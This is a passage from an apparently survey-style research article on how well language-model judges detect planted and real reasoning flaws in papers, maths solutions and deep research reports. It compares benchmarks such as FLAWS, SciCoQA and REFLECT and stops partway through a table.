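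The models were asked to look for errors, so a vague request to "review the paper" can't explain the misses. But the misses are weaker evidence than they seem that models are poor at checking, because Xi and colleagues had deliberately removed the easy errors. The model that wrote each error first judged whether it was too easy to find. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered paper, and the researchers discarded any error it found. Only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 39% of those written by Gemini remained.

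GPT-5's 39.1% is therefore its score on errors that GPT-5 or Gemini had already missed once, so it is a poor measure of how many errors GPT-5 would find in an unfiltered set. Even among the errors that GPT-5 had written and then missed, it found 30.9% in the main test. The scoring was somewhat more lenient in that test, but the result still suggests that one failed search is weak evidence that a model can't find an error.

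### One broken step in a short solution

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) reports much better results. The test used 450 maths solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human graders had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, for example by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule. Three models then judged whether the rewritten step followed. GPT-4.1 caught 82.7% of the errors, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% and OpenAI's o4-mini caught 92.0%. All three models caught the error in 79.8% of the solutions.

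The prompt in this test specified which step the judges should examine. When they had to find the broken step in the full solution, they chose the right one in only 56–68% of cases. They also reported errors in 40–55% of unaltered solutions. If 10 out of 100 solutions contained a broken step, o4-mini would flag about 9 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 sound ones, so only about one warning in five would be correct.

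Mittal and Arike used a single fixed prompt for each task and warn that better prompts might remove some of the failures.

### Why the two results differ

| | FLAWS | C²-Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whole machine-learning papers | Maths solutions of about 13 steps |
| Task | Find the error anywhere in the paper | Decide whether a given step follows |
| Easy errors | Removed | Kept |
| Main result | Best model found 39.1% | All three models caught 79.8% |

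Differences in model strength can't explain the gap. GPT-5 is stronger than any of the judges in C²-Faith, and both tests included a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which caught 94.7% of the broken steps when told where to look but found only 35.2% of the errors in papers.

Subject matter could explain some of it. The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical notation than those it missed, probably because a judge can compare symbols directly with earlier steps. The reasoning in a research report is mostly in words, so it may be harder to check.

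Length probably matters mainly because the judge has to search for the error. When o4-mini judged a single step, it made mistakes about as often in long solutions as in short ones. But it caught 92.0% of the breaks when told which step to check, and located only 68.0% when it had to search all the steps. A paper has hundreds of sentences to search. Short texts can still be difficult. In VAIR, where many solutions are only a few lines long, o1 missed three-quarters of the flaws.

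Removing easy errors may matter as much as length. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same models on the same errors in both short and long texts.

### Newer models find more errors

Tests on newer models give much higher scores. Besides the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues injected 180 errors into 15 papers in machine learning, the field Xi and colleagues used. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight subject areas. The table gives the best single-model result in each test.

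| Papers | Model and method | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, easy errors removed (FLAWS) | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 39.1% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% |
| Psychology | GPT-5.5, high reasoning setting | 71% |
| Eight subject areas | GPT-5.5 in a reviewing system | 71.6% |

The jump from 39.1% to 81.1% on machine-learning papers exaggerates the progress between models, because the errors in the newer test ranged from typos to reversed conclusions and had not been filtered similarly. The newer result does show that a model can find most of the errors injected into a paper of around nine pages, so neither length nor subject is an absolute barrier.

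Litvak made the psychology errors harder to find after models had easily found most of the first batch. However, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. A reviewer that raises enough objections will find some errors by luck. Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false alarms, so their results are stronger evidence that models can find errors.

VAIR offers the fairest comparison between generations, because every model graded the same solutions with the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 83.4%, higher than o1 and GPT-5, so those older scores no longer describe what the best models can do. The 39.1% in FLAWS and the scores of the three older judges in C²-Faith are probably outdated too, but those tests did not include the newest models. However, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, still gave full marks to at least a sixth of VAIR's flawed solutions.

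### Finding errors by solving the problem

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when the experts looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answers were right in every case.

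*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit of 98 physics questions with rejected answers attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark and only 8 to errors by the model.

In both cases, Astra solved the problems without seeing the experts' solutions, and the experts found their errors after comparing answers, so Astra was not checking anyone else's reasoning. Comparing answers reveals an error only when the error changes the answer, and every flaw in VAIR leaves the answer correct. Astra's success is therefore compatible with the view that models solve problems better than they check arguments.

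An evaluator could still use this ability on research reports. If a report's conclusion depends on a calculation, the evaluator can repeat the calculation from the original data and investigate any difference. The price-cut report would pass this check if sales happened to rise by 20%, even though its argument gave no reason to expect the rise.

### How far instructions can help

Some evidence suggests that stricter instructions make models reject more work without making them better at telling good work from bad. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a structured procedure for grading mathematical proofs. With the model Luna-6, the procedure reduced wrong acceptances of proofs written in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also increased wrong rejections and did not improve overall agreement with human graders.

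Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found a similar trade-off. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a physically impossible one. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later told four models that they could label a problem "flawed" if they named and explained the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

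Other instructions do improve checking. In the astrophysics test, longer prompts helped Claude and Gemini find more errors, and false alarms were rare for most reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that a prompt focused on verification raised two weaker models' average from 12.1% to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend.

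How well a model grades proofs also depends on the method it uses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument was fairest. Without any retraining, this agreed with expert grades better than an earlier grading method. But on proofs into which the researchers had put errors, the experts still agreed with one another more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with them.

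These results show that instructions can help a model check reasoning, but they also suggest that the model still misses many errors.

### Errors of omission

The models' most persistent difficulty is detecting missing material. When Litvak pooled every system's findings, they covered 93 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of a study's plans) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. No system flagged that the authors might have left out unfavourable results.

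Mittal and Arike also removed steps from maths solutions and asked judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the three judges still gave average ratings of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, one of the three, gave a lower average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and the missing steps.

A circular argument repeats a claim, which is visible in the text, and lacks independent evidence for it. In the price-cut report, a judge could notice that the forecast and the elasticity restate each other, as models usually did with VAIR's circular solutions. If different wording hides the repetition, the judge has to notice that the report gives no evidence of how customers respond to price.

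## The view that planted flaws are a poor stand-in for real ones

Most of the detection rates so far come from flaws that researchers injected into texts. A metric could catch many of these and still miss the flaws that people and models produce by accident, or the reverse. Researchers who inject flaws often raise this objection themselves. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and they warn in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the inserted bugs are quite different from a model's natural errors.

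### How a planted flaw can differ from a real one

The edit that plants a flaw may leave traces. For example, if an inserted sentence doesn't match the tone of the text around it, a judge may react to the mismatch without following the argument. A model may also be unusually good at finding flaws that it wrote itself.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (*SciCoQA*, 2026) tested whether models can find mismatches between a scientific paper and its published code. They collected 92 real mismatches that users of the code or teams trying to reproduce the papers had reported, and GPT-5 created 543 more by editing code. The researchers gave 22 models each paper with its code, asked for a list of mismatches, and counted how many of the known ones each model listed.

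| Model | Real mismatches found | Injected mismatches found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |

All three models found more of the injected mismatches than of the real ones, and the gap was widest for GPT-5, which had written the injected ones. GPT-5 may have recognised its own style, or it may look for the same kinds of mismatch that it tends to create.

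McAleese and colleagues checked whether tampering with code leaves traces by training classifiers to detect it. Small models struggled and larger ones did better. The small models' difficulty rules out very obvious traces, but the larger models could have succeeded by finding the bugs rather than traces of tampering.

An edit can also change a text's length or clarity. A tester could make the price-cut report circular by deleting its two-week price test, but that would also shorten the report. A judge that scores long reports higher would then lower the score, and the tester would record a detection. If the tester instead replaced the price test with several confident paragraphs restating the forecast, the same bias could raise the score and hide a real detection. Human checks on the edits, like those by Dycke and Gurevych, reduce this risk.

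The injected flaws may also be of unusual types. Testers often work from a list, and *Time to REFLECT* adapted its list from earlier studies. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared mistakes written by a model with those of real students. Faulty conditions and faulty boundaries made up 68% of the model's mistakes, while the students' mistakes were more varied. Yet human judges mistook 84% of the model's programs for students' work and rated its mistakes as more plausible than the real ones. So each flaw in a test can look realistic even when the whole set is unrepresentative.

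Differences in the type of mismatch probably explain part of the gap in *SciCoQA*. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the accompanying paper omitted. By the researchers' counts, such omissions made up about a third of the real mismatches but at most 22% of the injected ones.

Finally, the supposedly sound version may have flaws of its own. Litvak acknowledges that the original psychology papers had problems but did not assess them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked more closely at 20 papers and added every model-reported mismatch they could confirm. They ended up with 129 mismatches, more than six per paper, although the full dataset has only 92 real mismatches for 72 papers.

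Flaws already in a report can distort the comparison between the original and the version with a planted flaw. Suppose the original price-cut report already cherry-picks its sales history, and a tester adds a circular argument. A judge that gives both versions a low score for cherry-picking may have little room to score the second one lower, so it will seem to have missed the circular argument.

### What planting makes possible

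Defenders of planted flaws reply that no other method gives testers both a known answer and a controlled comparison. When a reviewer criticises an ordinary text, someone has to work out whether the criticism is right and what the reviewer missed. McAleese and colleagues found that their raters often disagreed about which of two reviews of a program was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug to check the reviews against.

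Injection also lets testers choose what to test. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) maps the claims in each paper and uses the map to control the type of error and grade its severity. Natural errors are harder to collect. *Tricky²* (2026) adds model-written bugs to programs that already contain human ones. It accepts that natural model errors would be more realistic, but says researchers can't collect enough of them because they often lack access to the code or a record of which parts a model wrote.

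Another disadvantage of published errors is that models may have seen the paper, or a discussion of its error, during training. In *SciCoQA*, most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers. Models won't have seen a newly injected flaw during training, though they may have seen the paper it was added to.

The controlled comparison matters most for metrics that give a score. If a naturally flawed report gets 40 points, the tester can't tell how many points it lost to the flaw, because there is no version without the flaw. With a matched pair of reports, one flawed and one not, the tester can find the loss by subtracting one score from the other.

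### Does failure on planted flaws predict failure on real ones?

One compromise view is that a metric will miss real flaws if it misses injected ones, but may still miss real flaws even if it catches injected ones. If this is right, RACE's low sensitivity to the flawed reports in the DREAM experiment would carry over to ordinary reports, but Reasoning Quality's high sensitivity might not.

McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with natural ones that human raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The natural bugs were less severe, and reviewers were more likely to catch all the serious problems in code with natural bugs. This contradicts the first half of the claim, which assumes that injected flaws are at least as easy to catch as real ones.

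The programmers deliberately made the inserted bugs hard to find. The researchers asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Xi and colleagues also removed errors that a model could easily find. A model that fails such a test could still catch many ordinary errors.

The natural bugs were also easier because the researchers chose only bugs that a person had already caught. To look for errors that people had missed, the team ran their AI reviewer on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the AI's review. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the AI's help, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some natural errors are therefore hard to notice, and collections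 of known errors will contain too few of them.

In *SciCoQA*, by contrast, the injected mismatches were easier to find than the real ones. Failure on injected flaws therefore predicts failure on real ones only if the injected flaws are no harder to detect, and testers need evidence of that for each set of injected flaws. The DREAM experiment provides no such evidence, so RACE's weak response doesn't by itself show that it would miss the flaws in ordinary reports.

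The second half of the claim has better support. McAleese and colleagues trained their AI reviewer, CriticGPT, mostly on inserted bugs. In its basic form, it outperformed ChatGPT by a wider margin on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A judge trained on injected flaws could similarly be better at finding those flaws than others.

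Injected flaws are still of some use for comparing models. Across the 22 models in *SciCoQA*, the share of injected mismatches a model found correlated very strongly with the share of real ones it found (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that injected mismatches are good for ranking models but that only real ones measure how well a model performs in absolute terms. The ranking is less reliable near the top, where GPT-5 came first on the injected mismatches but behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini on the real ones. A high correlation is also easier to get when models differ as widely as these did, finding anywhere from 5% to 70% of the injected mismatches.

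### Tests built on real errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains worked solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or described what was wrong with it. Some of the flaws are natural. The medical set, for example, contains models' own mistakes on exam questions selected to be hard for them. In the science set, by contrast, experts wrote the flawed solutions to graduate-level questions.

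The models had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. The best model identified the experts' error in 80.4% of the flawed medical solutions and 69.1% of the flawed science ones. The natural errors were not harder to find here, but the subjects differ too much for a fair comparison, and the science task was stricter because the model had to name the first error. Even when OpenAI's o3 had the correct solution beside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the author's in only 78.5% of cases.

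In these tests, GPT-4o separated correct science solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it was worse at identifying the errors. A metric may similarly give a flawed report a lower score for some reason other than the flaw, so it matters whether a judge can name the flaw.

Two tests use errors that researchers had acknowledged in their own papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built the SPOT benchmark from withdrawn papers and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could find it in the paper itself. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained the error. They excluded vague explanations and errors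 that a reader could not detect from the paper alone. Of the models tested, o3 did best on both.

| | SPOT | Zhang and Abernethy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83, from ten fields | 245, about half in mathematics |
| Known errors | 91 | One per paper |
| Problems a model could list | Any number | Up to five |
| Errors o3 found | 21.1% | 48.2% |

The same model found more than twice the share of errors in one test as in the other, so there is no single detection rate for real errors. One reason is that the tests have different mixes of error types. Duplicated images account for 27 of SPOT's 91 errors. Given four attempts, o3 found none of these, but it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs.

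Detection rates also depend on who judges the matches. Zhang and Abernethy had two models decide whether a reported problem matched the author's explanation, and counted a match only if both agreed. The detection rate for o3 would have been 50.2% with o3 as the only judge and 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge. In one case, Gemini accepted a complaint about an unnumbered equation as a match for an error in "equation 13", on the grounds that the two were probably the same. Injected flaws are easier to score because the tester knows exactly where they are.

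Newer models probably do better on real errors, but it is hard to say by how much. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 55.2% of 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs, and compares this with the best original result, 21.1%. But the older figure covers every type of error, including duplicated images. The newer test also used a grader that accepted mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error.

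Tests on real errors also have trouble counting false alarms. Son and colleagues consider errors missing from SPOT's list highly unlikely, and they count any report of one as wrong. By that standard, only 6.1% of o3's reports were correct. In *SciCoQA*, however, the researchers checked GPT-5's unlisted reports on 20 papers by hand and confirmed 86%.

Ignoring false alarms would be no better, because a model could find many real errors just by objecting to most articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes asking models whether published articles contained "clear errors". OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for between 58% and 95% of articles, depending on the journal.

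Injected flaws may also represent the reasoning flaws in deep research reports better than real errors in scientific papers do. SPOT's six categories include mislabelled chemicals and mismatched numbers, but not unsupported causal claims or cherry-picking. *Beyond Imitation* adds that both tests used prompts written specifically for finding errors, so they measure what a model can find when asked, not how an ordinary reviewing system behaves. For the same reason, they can't show whether a metric such as RACE would lower a report's score for such errors.

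The effect of text length can also be mistaken for a difference between real and injected flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found only one of 13 contradictions that a human expert had noticed in biomedical papers, but it found 12 when given only the relevant passages. Comparing these contradictions in full papers with injected ones in short passages would therefore make the real ones look much harder to find.

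### Human preference as a standard

Many developers test a metric by checking whether it prefers the same reports as people do, rather than whether it detects flaws. Du and colleagues tested RACE this way.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. The benchmark measures whether a report covers the necessary points, stays on topic, and supports its claims with suitable citations, but it does not assess the argument as a whole. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, taking 45–50 minutes per set. Two experts judged every set.

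The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie declared by only one expert as a disagreement. The benchmark matched the experts' judgments nearly as often, on 51.6% of pairs. Its rankings were closer to the experts' for whole systems (0.40) than for individual reports (0.25), on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Agreement also depended on how different the reports were. Hwang and colleagues found that the benchmark and the experts agreed on 83.7% of pairs when comparing only the highest- and lowest-ranked systems, but on 43.4% when comparing the two best. The two reports in a matched pair differ by design in only one respect, so they are more like reports from the two best systems. A metric could agree well with people about which system is best without detecting reasoning flaws.

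A more basic problem is that readers miss flaws too. Suppose people compare pairs of reports in which one report has a circular argument. In 30% of pairs, they notice the flaw and choose the sound report. In the other 70%, they choose the more polished report. Suppose also that the more polished report is the sound one in half of each group. A metric that always identifies the sound report would agree with these readers on 65% of pairs (30% + 35%). A metric that measures only polish would agree with them on 85% (70% + 15%), so the preference test would favour it even though it ignores the argument.

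These numbers are invented, but people do miss many flaws, as the PhD students in *DeepFact* did. Experts who know the subject better may miss fewer, but using them can also make a metric look worse. When Hwang and colleagues had experts judge answers to questions the experts had written themselves, the benchmark matched their preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs, compared with 65.0% of 60 pairs for questions that were only close to their field. With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

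Asking experts more specific questions had a clearer benefit. The benchmark's measure of coverage agreed with the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs in the second group, but agreement rose to 58.3% when the same experts rated coverage itself. Asking experts to look for reasoning flaws should likewise give a better standard than asking which report they prefer, though it still depends on the experts finding the flaws.

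### Comparing planted and real flaws of the same type

Researchers would have to run the same metrics on injected and real flaws of the same types to find out whether injected flaws are a good substitute. *SciCoQA* comes closest, because the same models were run on both kinds with the same instructions. But its two sets differed in flaw type, subject and length, and it covers mismatches between papers and code, not arguments in reports.

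Such a study could begin with ordinary deep research reports. Several experts would search each report independently for reasoning flaws, then agree on the type and location of every flaw they found. They would repair each flaw with as small an edit as possible, creating a matched pair in which the flaw arose naturally. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, so similar pairs already exist for proofs, although revisions often include other changes.

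For each real flaw, an editor would plant one of the same type in a sound passage of a similar report, at a similar distance from the related claims. The editor should not be a model that also judges reports in the study. Harmless edits to both sets of reports would show how much the scores change for reasons other than the flaws.

For each type of flaw, the researchers would then compare how far each metric's score falls for real and injected flaws. With 100 real and 100 injected flaws of one type, and detection rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points. A gap as large as GPT-5's in *SciCoQA* would be easy to see, but a gap of 10 points could go unnoticed. The study would still miss any real flaw that none of the experts had found.

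## Whether narrower questions make judges catch more flaws

Injected flaws may not resemble real ones, but they let researchers test why judges miss errors by keeping the judge and the flaw the same and changing only the question. If a narrower question makes the judge catch many more flaws, its instructions were the problem; if it makes no difference, the limit is more likely the judge's ability. ReportLogic's tailored criteria raised agreement with experts rather than the number of known flaws caught, and DREAM combined its probing questions with search tools, so neither shows whether narrower questions alone make judges catch more flaws.

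*Time to REFLECT*, which researchers at Yale University and IBM published in May 2026, comes closer to testing this. Its benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 matched pairs from deep research systems, and the researchers varied how they questioned the judges.

### How REFLECT's pairs were made

Of the 472 pairs, 200 are final reports and 272 are records of how a system did its research. In 140 of the 272, the flaw is in planning, reflection or the use of evidence, and in the other 132 it is in the use of tools. About half of the 140 contain fabricated or omitted evidence. REFLECT's "reasoning" category therefore concerns how a system conducts its research, while flaws in a report's argument come under "report quality".

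A language model made each pair by rewriting one passage or research step to contain a flaw. It was given the flaw's definition and told to keep the text fluent and change nothing else. After automatic filtering, two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked that only the altered version had the flaw and that the edit had introduced no other major flaw. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.86). The originals could still contain flaws elsewhere, but these appeared in both versions.

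The reports have seven types of flaw:

| Flaw | Pairs | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | Cut the explanation of how a financial model works |
| Topical misalignment | 30 | Moved from universities' readiness for online teaching to the design of teaching software |
| Bad citation | 26 | Swapped two citation numbers |
| Omitted evidence | 28 | Replaced specific links between UN goals with a vague statement that they are connected |
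| Fabrication | 29 | Changed "selenate" to "selenite" |
| Poor expression | 30 | Changed "admits" to "admit" |
| Incoherence | 29 | Swapped two recommendations, so that each was attached to the wrong situation |

Of the edits, only incoherence and omitted evidence (57 pairs in all) are close to reasoning flaws, and incoherence also includes poor organisation. Some of the other edits are tiny. One wrong verb ending hardly justifies a lower mark for a whole report, and a judge that reads only the report is unlikely to notice two swapped citation numbers.

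Fourteen models judged the pairs holistically, scoring each version separately with a rubric. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best results for tool use (54.5%) and report quality (47.5%), and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the best result for reasoning (45.7%). On incoherence alone, GPT-OSS-120B reached 65.5%, or 19 of 29 pairs.

### How ties lower the scores

A judge succeeds on a pair only if the sound version gets a strictly higher score than the flawed one:

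S(sound) > S(flawed).

A tie counts as a failure. Ties are likely because judges give whole-number marks, which a small flaw can easily leave unchanged. Judges give either one overall mark from 1 to 10 or several marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers average.

Consider two imaginary judges, each scoring 100 pairs:

| | Sound version higher | Tie | Flawed version higher | REFLECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
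| Cautious judge | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40% |
| Guessing judge | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

The cautious judge favours the sound version eight times as often as the flawed one, yet it scores lower than a judge that guesses on every pair, because ties earn no credit. The chance level is therefore 50% only for a judge that never ties. A judge that ties on a share t of pairs and guesses on the rest would score (1 − t) / 2 on average, or 20% if it ties on 60% of them.

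*Time to REFLECT* does not report tie rates, but some of its results imply that ties were common. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. A judge that detected no flaws and rarely tied would have gotten about half of them right by chance, so Qwen3-32B almost certainly gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair.

The uncertainty about ties matters more for the stronger judges. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 52.5% of the report pairs, which could mean that it never preferred a flawed report, if all of those failures were ties, or that it did no better than guessing, if none were. Either way, in more than half of the pairs its scores would not have led a user to the sound report.

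### Judging one passage at a time

The researchers also had four of the models judge single passages or research steps. The table gives their scores for report quality, in per cent.

| Judge | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric | Whole report, no rubric | Passage, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 45.5 | 14.5 | 37.6 |
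| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 34.0 | 10.5 | 25.4 |

Every judge did better on passages than on whole reports. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 gained 17 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24. Without one, GPT-5.4 gained less than 3 points, which could be due to chance, given that there were about 200 pairs. On the research records, the gains ranged from 19 to 34 points.

The likely reason is that a flaw that spoils one paragraph should lower the mark for that paragraph much more than the mark for a 20-page report. But the scores could also rise because ties become rarer, even if the judge detects no more flaws. Suppose a judge of whole reports favours the sound version in 30 pairs out of 100, ties in 60 and favours the flawed version in 10. If a new format breaks 40 of those ties at random, with 20 going each way, the judge favours the sound version in 50 pairs, ties in 20 and favours the flawed version in 30.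 The REFLECT score rises from 30% to 50%, but the sound version's lead is still 20 pairs.

More importantly, *Time to REFLECT* doesn't say whether the judge scored every passage of each report or only the one that the editor had altered. Its fine-grained prompt for research records shows the judge the question, the steps completed so far and a single next step, but the paper prints no such prompt for reports. It explains the gains by saying that fine-grained judging makes the altered passage "directly visible", which suggests that the judge scored that passage alone.

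If so, the judge had a hint that nobody can give in practice, because a user doesn't know where a report's flaws are. Such a hint can help a lot, as it did for o4-mini in the C²-Faith test on maths solutions.

Without the hint, a user would have to score every passage and combine the marks. Suppose a report has 40 passages, and the mark for each varies by about 0.3 points from run to run. The difference between two reports' totals would then vary by about 0.3 × √80 ≈ 2.7 points, enough to hide a one-point drop in the flawed passage. Comparing only the lowest mark in each report would keep the drop visible, but one unfairly low mark could then make a sound report look flawed.

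Holistic judging, which considers the whole text, did better on topical misalignment, presumably because a passage that drifts off the subject can look fine by itself. It also did better on shallow reflection, where a system summarizes its findings without identifying what is missing. Fine-grained judging did better on repetitive searches, omitted evidence, poor expression and incomplete coverage. This breakdown covers only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 26 to 40 pairs for most types of flaw.

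Other tests of splitting a judgement into parts have had mixed results. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, added more and more factual errors to correct answers to 100 questions. A metric that split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the correct answer tracked the errors better than judges that gave one score. But *SESSE* (2026), which broke each comparison of two answers into sub-questions, found no significant difference from holistic judging with written reasoning when the judge was capable. It did worse on reasoning and code, mainly because sub-questions couldn't establish whether a whole derivation was correct or a program ran. Splitting a text works better when each part can be checked alone, as with facts, than when correctness depends on how the parts fit together.

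### Rubrics, written reasoning and several candidates

On REFLECT's reports, a rubric helped all four judges, whether they scored whole reports or passages. The largest gain was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on passages, from 23.2% to 56.9%. On research records the effect was mixed, and Qwen3-32B's score on single steps fell from 34.3% to 21.4%. REFLECT suggests that weaker judges struggle to track a long record and give several consistent marks at once. Part of the benefit on reports may again come from fewer ties, since an average of several marks can take more values than one overall mark.

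The researchers also asked judges to write a short analysis before giving a mark. Writing the analysis made rubrics more helpful mainly when stronger judges assessed reports, and the effects were mixed when judges assessed research records. The most accurate set-ups combined written analysis with pairwise judging, but cost more.

Developers often use judges to pick the best of several drafts, so *Time to REFLECT* also grouped each sound version with four to seven flawed ones. The judge succeeded only if it gave the sound version the highest score outright. Accuracy fell, more for research records than for reports. Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because a tie with any one flawed version counts as a failure. A developer who breaks such ties at random would still choose the sound draft some of the time.

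### A checklist for security reports

Okada, Oba and Yanai of Panasonic report a much higher figure in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026). Their system, MESSALA, evaluates security analysts' reports on possible cyberattacks, and it identified 86.4% of injected defects.

MESSALA uses a checklist based on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. A model marks the report on each item with a simple prompt. Separately, it turns each item into a few questions specific to the report. One item is whether the report explains why it attributes an incident to normal operations. If the report gives maintenance work as the cause, the questions include whether it describes the work concretely and whether the timing fits the unusual network traffic. MESSALA then combines the two evaluations into a mark from 1 to 5 and written feedback.

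For the test, the team injected defects into good reports, producing 44 flawed ones. In 12 of these, they kept the observed facts and the conclusion but removed the warrants (the assumptions and explanations connecting the two). MESSALA's feedback at least partly identified the defect in 10 of the 12. By contrast, the models that graded maths solutions in VAIR did badly on missing steps.

The 86.4% combines full and partial successes. The comparison method used the same checklist with only the simple prompt.

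| | Clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed | Clear or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESSALA | 29 | 9 | 6 | 86.4% |
| Simple prompt | 16 | 15 | 13 | 70.5% |

If only clear identifications count, MESSALA's rate is 66% and the simple prompt's is 36%. The report-specific questions therefore seem to have helped the judge most in stating exactly what was wrong, although MESSALA also had the advantage of combining two evaluations.

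MESSALA's task was very different from REFLECT's:

| | *Time to REFLECT* | Okada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Deep research reports and research records | Short security reports |
| Flaw | One small edit in one place | One or more defects, which could affect several parts |
| Questions | General qualities of a report or record | Items specific to security reports |
| Success | Sound version scores strictly higher | Feedback mentions the defect, at least partly |

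The team categorised the defects using the same 11 criteria that underlie the checklist, so MESSALA checked for the very things that were missing. This overlap is reasonable for a security centre that knows what its reports should contain, but it makes the 86.4% figure a poor guide to how well a general judge would find unexpected flaws in a market analysis.

The two success rules also measure different abilities. A judge can succeed on a REFLECT pair without identifying the flaw, by giving the flawed version a lower score for some other reason. MESSALA required the feedback to mention the defect, but its authors decided by hand what counted as a partial match. For pairwise judgements, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a stricter rule than REFLECT. It counts a judge's explanation as correct only if the explanation names the injected error. A general statement that one answer is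 more accurate does not count.

### How often judges fault sound text

A judge that objects to everything will find every flaw, but it gets no credit under REFLECT's rule because giving both versions equally low marks counts as a tie. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a judge makes false complaints about a sound report, and it doesn't include harmless edits as a control.

Okada and colleagues did not run their defect test on sound reports, so some of MESSALA's successes may be criticisms it would also have made of sound reports. Its feedback covered only items marked 3 or below, which encourages criticism. Three experienced practitioners rated the accuracy of its feedback on ordinary reports at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the simple prompt, and one said MESSALA sometimes overemphasised minor issues. A version that used only the detailed questions was too harsh. A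 preliminary check provides some evidence that the defects themselves lowered the marks. A model's marks fell by about a point on the criteria each defect should affect, and by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the others.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge accepted unfaithful answers and rejected faithful ones as they added narrower questions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read 160 answers that models had written from source texts. Human annotators had found half of the answers faithful to the sources and half unfaithful. The judge either gave a free verdict or answered a list of yes-or-no checks, and an answer had to pass every check.

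| Instructions | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
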